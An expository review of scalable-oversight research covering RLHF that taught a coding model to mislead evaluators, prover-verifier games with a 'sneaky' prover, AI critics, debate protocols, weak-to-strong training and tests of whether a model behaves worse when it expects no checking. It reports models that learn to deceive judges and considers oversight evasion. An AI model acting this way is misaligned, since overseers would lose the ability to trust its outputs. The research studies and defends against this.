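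In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training a model to please people, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes its mistakes harder for them to see. They started with a 7-billion-parameter coding model trained on reference solutions to APPS problems.

The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train on, so they observed how people evaluate code and imitated it. Their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation among the evaluators themselves.

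Ten engineering and computer science students then judged programs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The benchmark's full test suite, with an average of 34 tests per problem, determined which programs were correct.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that evaluators accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
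| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, while correctness barely improved. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. But its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's usually failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

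When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model improved and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the shallow reward was the cause. An automatic detector that reads a model's internal activations did little better than guessing on this model, although it had been almost perfect at spotting bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code.

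The group of ten evaluators was small, and although nine of them made more errors after the training, the increase only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). A parallel experiment on QuALITY, with 35 evaluators and a three-minute limit, found the same pattern. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. False passes, the usual weakness of test suites, don't inflate the 47.9%, because it covers only programs that failed at least one test. The larger reservation is that the coding model learned to satisfy the kind of quick test that people write and never trained on real human ratings.

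### Solutions trained to be easy to check

A model might instead learn to write answers that a judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For comparison, they first trained a model only to reach the right final answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and contractors with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

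The alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Unlike the mechanical checkers described so far, this verifier is a language model and can be wrong. It learns to score how likely a solution is to be correct. The prover is prompted to be either "helpful" and write correct solutions or "sneaky" and write wrong ones, and in both roles it should write solutions that the verifier accepts. In each round, a fresh verifier trains on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the starting model and the earlier provers, and then a fresh prover trains against that verifier.

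Let *V′* be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. The prover's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not,}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The helpful prover's role is to give correct solutions and the sneaky prover's is to give wrong ones, so the sneaky prover gets the highest reward for a wrong solution that the verifier rates far above average. Another version of the reward, which put correctness ahead of persuasion, worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers developed different styles under that reward, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning anything about the mathematics.

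Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and were correct much more often. It still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers, a shortfall that the paper calls a "legibility tax".

The sneaky prover also improved. Its early solutions had several obvious mistakes, while later ones might have only one, such as translating a phrase of the problem into the wrong equation. Contractors got worse at catching the errors, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study may have been flawed. The training made honest solutions easier for people to check, but it didn't help them catch the sneaky prover's mistakes.

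Both players were trained using correct answers, so the experiment did not test judges who lack those answers. The automatic grader also checked only final answers, while the contractors were told to judge the whole solution, so the two could disagree about a solution that reached the right number through a bad argument.

### Critics that look for bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) instead gave the judge an assistant, CriticGPT. This model, from the GPT-4 family, reads a question and a program and comments on specific lines.

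The team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one, so the experimenters knew in advance what a critic should find, much as with a planted problem. However, contractors rather than a program scored the critiques. Without knowing who or what had written each critique, they rated whether it mentioned the known bug.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. The result is more impressive because the contractors who inserted the bugs had been asked to keep only those that a model critic missed at least once in three attempts. On mistakes that a model had made itself, contractors preferred a model's critique to a person's 63% of the time.

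The models also invented problems. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. A critic that objected to every line would be useless, even though it would catch every bug. McAleese and colleagues found that people working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone. They reported fewer imaginary or trivial problems than the model did by itself, but more than people working alone.

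CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious. Without a critique, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison slightly overstates the critic's effect, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. There was also no checker for these answers, so the critiques may have persuaded some contractors of faults that weren't there.

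McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs leads to better training data and so to a better model. They didn't test this, because that would have required training models with and without the critic's help and comparing the programs those models wrote.

### Debate, a single adviser, or no help

Debate gives the judge two opposing arguments. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes three experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

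Much of the early work on debate used QuALITY stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. This gave the debaters more information than the judge, but a superhuman system would also reason better than its judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added tasks in mathematics, code and logic on which the debaters and the judge had the same information. The study covered nine tasks with 128 questions each, with Gemini 1.5 Pro arguing and four models of varying strength judging.

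For the mathematics and code task, another model wrote 32 Python programs for each GSM8K problem. The team ran them and picked one that produced the stored answer and one that produced a different answer. The debaters argued over which program was right, and the judge had to decide without running either.

Debate consistently beat consultancy. That is a low bar, as Kenton and colleagues point out, because half of the time a consultancy judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. A better question is whether the judge does better with a debate than with no help at all. On the five text tasks where judge and debaters had the same information, the results were mixed:

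| Judge | Debate compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

One p-value of 0.037 among four comparisons is weak evidence of a benefit. These results also pool the questions on mathematics, code and logic with those on general knowledge and science.

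The judges' mistakes help to explain the lack of benefit. One of the tasks, PrOntoQA, consists of logic puzzles built from invented facts, so the right answer is known by construction. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on these puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, even though the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument. Longer debates would not obviously help a judge that fails to use the information it already has, and three rounds were no better than one.

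The team also tested letting the stronger model pick its own side, as it would in practice. On the same five tasks, it picked the right answer 84% of the time. In consultancy, judges found the model as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. When a second model argued back, judges caught many more of the first model's wrong choices but also rejected more of its right ones. If the model were trained on the judges' verdicts, consultancy would tend to reinforce whichever answers the model already favoured, and debate would do so less.

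### Does a protocol reward the truth?

A judge's accuracy depends partly on how often the model advising it is honest. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to argue for on GSM8K questions, it chose the correct one over 90% of the time. A judge that believed whatever it said would therefore be more than 90% accurate while providing no oversight.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, use this example to argue for a different measure, the agent score difference (ASD). The experimenter runs each question twice. In one run the agent, the model being judged, argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability $p_{\text{true}}$. In the other run the agent argues for the false answer, and the judge gives *that* answer a probability $p_{\text{false}}$. Then

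$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}.$$

If the judge believes an honest agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29, so an agent that wants to be believed does better by telling the truth. The credulous judge gives both agents a probability of 1, so its ASD is 0 and honesty has no advantage. A negative ASD would mean that an agent does better by lying.

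The measure needs a known right answer for each question, because the experimenter has to tell the agent which side to argue. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used 100 GSM8K questions with plausible, model-written wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the agents were stronger models, some of which had a calculator that the judge lacked. The scores below can range from −2 to 2. They use squared errors instead of logarithms, which keeps them finite.

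| Protocol | ASD |
|---|---|
| No help | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |

The judge sees the same thing in both runs when it is unaided or when both sides of a debate speak at once, so $p_{\text{false}}$ is $1 - p_{\text{true}}$ and the score is $4p_{\text{true}} - 2$. The unaided judge therefore gave the right answer an average probability of about 81%, and simultaneous debate raised this to 85% or 86%. The gain is modest and comes from a small experiment with a single judge, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call for more questions and more models.

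Consultancy, in which the judge questions the agent, made the judge much easier to mislead than showing it a single argument did. In Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, people gained a lot from questioning a model, but nobody had told that model to defend wrong answers.

Both debate studies depend on models arguing for falsehoods when asked. Kenton and colleagues note that their debaters had been trained to be honest, which may have made them worse at this. A model that had learned to deceive could be more persuasive than one instructed to deceive.

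### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A checker that returns only "pass" or "fail" can show that a judge was right to reject an answer, but not why the judge rejected it. Suppose a judge reviews 100 faulty programs. It finds the bug in 40 of them and rejects another 30 because the code looks untidy. The checker fails all 100 programs, so all 70 rejections count as correct. If the model that writes the programs then learns to write tidy code with the same bugs, the judge will reject only 40, a drop that couldn't have been predicted from its 70% score.

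*FindTheFlaws* (2025) is a collection of solutions in which experts have marked the specific errors, so researchers can check whether a judge noticed the real ones.

Once an expert has marked the errors in a solution, an experimenter can ask the judge where the solution goes wrong and compare its answer with the expert's. McAleese and colleagues did much the same by checking whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug. But the comparison can no longer be mechanical. *FindTheFlaws* used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to decide whether a model had found the error that the experts marked, and acknowledges that this may introduce bias. The location of an error can also be ambiguous. If a solution finds that *x* is 5 and then continues with *x* = 3, one reader may place the error in the line that changed the value and another in the first calculation that used it.

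When a judge rejects a program, an experimenter can check part of the judge's reason by machine. The judge must supply an input on which the program fails. The experimenter then runs the program on that input and compares the result with the correct output, which must come from a trusted source such as a reference solution. A judge who objects only to the formatting will have no such input. The same method works for a false mathematical claim that has a counterexample, which Lean can confirm. It doesn't work for an invalid proof of a true theorem, because no counterexample exists, and it can't show that a judge who *accepted* an answer understood it.

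### How the gap in ability matters

Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover with verifiers of different sizes. Training went similarly when the verifier's initial training had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the computing power used for the prover's. When it had used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were also hard to follow and the verifier did not get better at resisting deception.

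They suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. They also concede that better training settings might have made either extreme work. Within the range of sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the initial round, none of three kinds of attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size, but some kept working for several rounds against verifiers a thousandth of its size.

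The judges in Kenton and colleagues' study followed a similar pattern. The weakest judge and the one equal to the debaters both did worse with debate than without it. Kenton and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the equal judge, which is that it could already solve the problems as well as the debaters and so had little to learn from them. The agreement between the two studies is suggestive, but one trained its models while the other only prompted them, and neither tested more than a few gaps in ability between judge and debaters.

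The kind of gap seems to matter more than its size. When judges couldn't see the article a question was about, debate clearly helped all but the weakest of them. The debaters quoted passages from the article, and software confirmed that each quotation was genuine. Kenton and colleagues observe that in an earlier experiment on QuALITY, such quotations seemed to help judges more than the arguments did. Debate may therefore have worked best where a machine had already checked part of the evidence, whereas in mathematics and code the judge had to follow the reasoning itself.

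Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest giving debaters in mathematics a similar tool, formal verification, on problems as hard as those in FrontierMath. If Lean confirmed individual steps, the judge would only have to decide whether those steps together answer the question. Experimenters would need to keep the tool from settling the whole question, or the debate would contribute nothing.

None of these experiments involved mathematics or code beyond human ability. Their mathematics was mostly at school level, and the judges struggled because they were small models or people with little time. *FindTheFlaws* reported in 2025 that the best models matched or exceeded its conservative estimates of expert performance on most of its datasets, so those datasets are suitable only for experiments with weaker judges. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues trained their debaters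 to win. Wen and colleagues' evaluators became considerably less reliable after the model trained against a version of the evaluators' own tests, so a judge's accuracy with prompted debaters may not last once training rewards the debaters for persuading the judge.

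## Which oversight questions can a checker not answer?

An experiment with an error-free checker, problems no human could solve, and debaters trained to win could accurately measure how many right answers a student gave and how many wrong ones a judge accepted. But people who worry about supervising advanced AI also want to know whether a system has the right goal and will behave as well where nobody can check its work.

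### Was the goal the right one?

A checker compares an answer with a specification fixed beforehand. Suppose a hospital asks a model for a program that decides who gets the next donated kidney, and the specification is to maximize the expected years of life gained. A proof can show that the program does this for every possible waiting list, but not that the hospital should prefer this rule to helping the sickest patient or the one who has waited longest.

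One reply is that people can formalize far more than they assume. Probability and computation were loose everyday ideas until mathematicians defined them exactly. Someone who can't define a good answer can often list conditions that every good answer must meet, and programs can check many of those conditions. People would then have to check only the question, as Miranda proposes for mathematics.

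A research proposal is a good test of this view. Suppose a model proposes an experiment on whether debate helps a weak judge. The experiment would use 200 questions with debate and a separate 200 without, and the predicted effect is a rise in the judge's accuracy from 70% to 75%.

| Part of the proposal | What a program can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | The experiment has only about a 20% chance of detecting the expected rise (an 80% chance would take about 1,250 questions per condition) | Whether a rise of five points would matter |
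| Scoring software | It gives the right score on examples with known answers | Whether the score reflects good judgement |
| Choice of questions | The code assigns them to the two conditions at random | Whether they resemble the work people need to oversee |
| Earlier research | The cited papers exist and contain the quoted passages | Whether the idea is new and interesting |

The middle column supports the reply, since the sample-size check alone would reveal a serious flaw in the proposal. One could also turn some of the right-hand column into predictions, such as whether other researchers will reproduce the result within two years, and check them against what happens without relying on anyone's opinion. But someone still has to decide whether reproducibility is a good measure of a proposal's worth, and a model trained on this measure could learn to propose safe, dull experiments. Formalization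 makes that judgement easier to manage, because people can debate a measure once and then apply it to thousands of proposals, but no checker can confirm that they chose a good measure.

Leike describes a test that doesn't require a full definition of good work. Someone inserts a subtle flaw into a real answer, as in the CriticGPT study. Evaluators see the original or the altered version, chosen at random, and try to find the flaw with or without an AI assistant. In the debate proposal, the flaw could be that the judge sees easier questions with debate than without. An audience member objected that evaluators might notice signs of the alteration rather than the flaw, and Leike agreed that this could be difficult to prevent. The test covers only flaws that somebody knew how to introduce. It can show that an evaluator recognizes a worse proposal, but not whether the original was worth carrying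 out.

### What had the student already learned from checkers?

Developers now routinely use RLVR to train models in mathematics and code. If such a model later becomes the student in a weak-to-strong experiment, it will already have learned from correct verdicts on many similar problems. The weak supervisor's labels may do little more than prompt it to use that training. In that case, a high PGR would mostly reflect the earlier training with a checker rather than the weak supervision.

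Burns and colleagues call an earlier version of this concern pretraining leakage. Skills that their student models had seen in human-written text may have been easier to bring out than skills no human has displayed. RLVR is a more direct leak, because it rewards correct answers on the same kind of task.

Experiments without real supervision suggest that a student's earlier training can matter more than its supervision. In a common form of RLVR, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Researchers replaced the checker's verdicts with random ones. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by 21.4 percentage points on 500 problems from MATH. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so anyone who mistook the random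 rewards for a weak supervisor would conclude that it had recovered 74% of the improvement from correct rewards. The gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME problems, and Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

Memorization explains part of this. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each of the 500 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and reached the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. A related Qwen model was given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and answered it correctly. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement when Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that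 random rewards cause a model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

But random rewards can also help on new problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took copies of OLMo 2 from different points in its original training and trained them on generated arithmetic word problems. Neither correct nor random rewards helped the early copies. In copies from the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from a starting score of 2.5%, while random ones raised it by 4.3. OLMo 2 then went through mid-training, a stage of further training on selected, more task-focused data. In copies from soon after this stage began, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%. But four of the eight runs produced most of that gain, and at some later points random rewards lowered the average score.

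Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with meaningless text, keeping only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs with random rewards still raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction was apparently enough, in a lucky run, to bring out an ability the model already had.

Researchers disagree about what causes the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes them to the model's accuracy, since a model that is usually right gives few wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Mao and colleagues found that two versions of OLMo 2 improved by different amounts after training on identical answers and rewards, so the accuracy of the answers can't be the full explanation.

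The weak-to-strong experiments described earlier used supervisors whose labels carried some information, so their results may have a different cause. Tolerance of bad labels varies with the student model and the subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers corrupted. Llama's performance declined once half were wrong, as did Qwen's on graph problems.

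Defenders of weak-to-strong training can reply that bringing out existing knowledge was always the aim. Theory supports this view. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that pre-training is what makes it possible for a student to surpass its supervisor. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for small neural networks that a weak supervisor can bring out knowledge from pre-training. The reply works only if the student acquired its knowledge without correct labels for the task, because nobody will have such labels for the work that matters most.

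In an image recognition experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to label pictures for two newer models already trained on unlabeled images. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.58 for one model and 0.42 for the other. Weak supervision can therefore bring out knowledge that a model learned without labels, although people can easily recognize the objects in most pictures.

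The supervisor may also contribute knowledge of its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) separates the student's existing knowledge from knowledge only the supervisor had. The supervisor's knowledge contributed at least as much as the student's to fitting the training data. On new data, though, the student behaved more like a strong model trained on correct labels than like its supervisor.

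A clean experiment in mathematics or code would need two students that differ only in whether they have trained against a checker for the task:

1. Take a model from the end of pre-training, before any mathematics-focused training, and make two copies.
2. Train one copy by RLVR on the kind of problem in the experiment, and the other for equally long on something unrelated.
3. From each copy, train three students, using the weak supervisor's labels, random labels and correct labels.
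4. Test all of them on newly generated problems.

If the weak labels help students with and without earlier RLVR much more than random labels do, the improvement comes from the supervisor. If they help only the students with earlier RLVR, most of the improvement probably comes from the checker's verdicts. Comparing weak labels with random ones isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because weak labels could do better merely by eliciting more effectively an ability that students had learned through RLVR.

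The starting model must also be able to learn the task, or there will be no strong ceiling to measure. OLMo 2 at the end of pre-training looks suitable for simple arithmetic, since correct rewards helped it a great deal and random rewards hardly helped. Mao and colleagues left out models from later stages because earlier reward signals would have made the results harder to interpret. This design still leaves human-written solutions in the pre-training text. Avoiding them would require problems unlike any that people have solved.

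### Do weak models make the same mistakes as people?

Most weak-to-strong experiments use a small model in place of a person. That works only if the small model's mistakes affect the student the same way a person's would.

Burns and colleagues showed that the pattern of mistakes in training labels can matter as much as their number. In a simplified test on science questions, they trained students on labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of error. When the errors were random, the student became considerably more accurate than its labels. When the errors came from a supervisor whose reasoning the student could reproduce exactly, the student copied them and improved little. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the small supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. But a superhuman model that has read a great deal of human writing might be very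 good at predicting human mistakes, and so might learn to repeat them.

The most detailed comparison of human and model errors uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new one. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers from an existing study of more than 1,700 people and from two language models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. They then searched for short programs that reproduced each wrong answer exactly, and found them for about half of the answers.

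People and models often made similar mistakes. In one puzzle, the rule is to color the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent mistake was to color the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Both people and models tended to settle on rules that were too simple, and the most common error for both was to rely on the wrong feature.

But people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. The correlation between people's success rates and each model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between the models. Three of the four sets of model answers came from the same model, which would make the models look more alike. LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell a human error from a model's error on the same puzzle. In the two settings where the model was less accurate than people, the classifiers correctly picked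 which error was the human's 68% to 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In the two where it was more accurate, they did so 57% to 63% of the time, which wasn't reliably better than chance.

This complicates weak-to-strong experiments, which deliberately use weak models as supervisors. If the pattern holds elsewhere, weak models make the mistakes that least resemble a person's. However, the classifiers detected only errors that a short program could reproduce, and the comparison between people and models covered just 56 puzzles.

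Other studies find a closer match. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When a model with half a billion parameters answered incorrectly, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 51.6% of the time, and a model with 72 billion parameters did so 59.3% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changes in the context or framing of everyday reasoning problems affected people and 46 language models in similar ways.

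People and models may fail the same item in different ways. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) asked models to recall strings of digits. In one version of the test, 87% of the models' wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's. The models often repeated the whole string with only a digit or two wrong, which people rarely do.

None of these studies measured how people judge work they can't understand at all. Someone faced with an incomprehensible proof might go by its length, confident tone or neat layout, and a student model might easily learn these habits. When Burns and colleagues put the errors on the longest examples, the student learned to reproduce them much faster than it learned a weak model's errors. If people's mistakes are similarly predictable, experiments with small models make human supervision look better than it is.

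A checker can't predict how people will err, but it makes their errors measurable. Experimenters could ask people to judge proofs or programs far beyond their understanding, and compare their errors with those of a small model on the same items. They could then train a student directly on the people's labels. Burns and colleagues suggested something similar in 2023, with eight-year-olds supervising the strongest models. Training a model to imitate people's mistakes would be cheaper, but it would need new human data for each kind of task. In the memory study, examples of human answers made a model considerably more humanlike when they came from the same task, but had almost no effect when they came from a different one.

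### Is checkable work easier to supervise?

A wrong proof contains at least one step that doesn't follow, and a wrong program fails on at least one input. An overseer who can't evaluate the whole proof or program can still reject it once someone points to that step or input. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, call such evidence a witness and base a method of comparing models on it. An answer counts as correct unless another model finds a specific error and a panel of models confirms it. If the panel disagrees, a person decides. They tried this on mathematics with eight models, and the ranking stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human judges.

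That is encouraging for weak overseers, but mathematics is a favorable test case. Marro and colleagues say some domains lack witnesses, including those where evaluation is subjective. A plan can also be bad without containing any clear mistake. Suppose a plan to reorganize a school system depends on ten independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being right. A critic who examines them one at a time may find nothing to reject, but the chance that all ten are right is about 35%.

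Leike thinks evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields, and expects this to hold for research, including AI alignment research. His examples include sport, where spectators can tell who is winning, and smartphones, which people can choose between without being able to build one. He is less sure that anyone has a good way to recognize sound economic policy. An experimenter can make checkable work harder to supervise, for example by presenting a proof as continuous prose or asking about a whole software project instead of one function. This hides the separate steps from the supervisor, but the task still has a definite right answer.

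Researchers who apply a result to uncheckable work must assume that the method worked for reasons unrelated to what made the original task checkable. In particular, for the same gap in ability, the supervisor must be no more likely to approve bad work, and the student no more likely to exploit this, when the task isn't precisely stated and its errors can't be isolated. Nobody can test this assumption directly, because the right answers aren't available. Experiments in synthetic worlds require a similar assumption, that those worlds resemble real inquiry closely enough. Results can fail to carry over even between checkable settings or between models. For example, the automated researchers' method gave no clear improvement on Claude Sonnet 4.

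### Why did the model give the right answer?

Two models can produce the same valid proof even if one is trying to find a correct argument and the other is trying to pass whatever check it expects. Lean accepts both proofs, so its verdict doesn't distinguish the models. The difference would appear only where a bad argument could pass the check, which is where people would most need to know about it.

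In a 2023 talk, Leike described how this could undermine a plan for supervising increasingly hard tasks. People would train an assistant on tasks they can evaluate themselves, then use it to help them evaluate harder tasks, and so on through further levels. He worried that a system might know better than its supervisors which level a task belongs to. It could recognize a task too hard for the current level of supervision and conclude, in his words, "now I get to do whatever I want". He said he did not know how to solve this.

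A held-out verifier allows a partial test, because the model doesn't need to know that it exists. An experimenter could randomly divide difficult problems into two groups, tell the model that Lean will check its proofs for the first group, and tell it that a person with no tools will spend ten minutes reading its proofs for the second. The experimenter would then check both groups with Lean. If 80% of the proofs in the first group are valid and only 65% in the second, the model's performance depends on how it expects its work to be checked.

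Such a difference wouldn't establish a motive. The model might be trying to deceive the reader, or it might take the mention of a ten-minute reading as a request for a short, informal argument. The experimenter could look for signs of deception, such as whether the model hides gaps it has found in its own reasoning, but those signs also require interpretation.

Finding no difference would be even harder to interpret. After extensive training against checkers, a model may treat every problem in mathematics or code as checkable, whatever the instructions say. It would then behave well in both groups, and the experiment would not show how it behaves when it treats a problem as uncheckable. Mathematics and code are the best subjects for scoring, but it may be harder there than in any other subject to get a model to treat a problem as uncheckable.

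Experimenters could get around this by using open problems. They could ask a model today whether certain unsettled statements are true, record its answers, reasons and confidence, and wait until someone proves or disproves the statements. No checker can determine whether the model is right when it answers, so it has good reason to believe that nobody will find out soon. The experimenters could later compare its accuracy and honesty on these problems with its record on problems that already had a checker. The two sets of problems would have to be similarly difficult, and only the statements that someone eventually settles would count. A model that expected rapid progress in automated proof might also guess that its answers would be checked.
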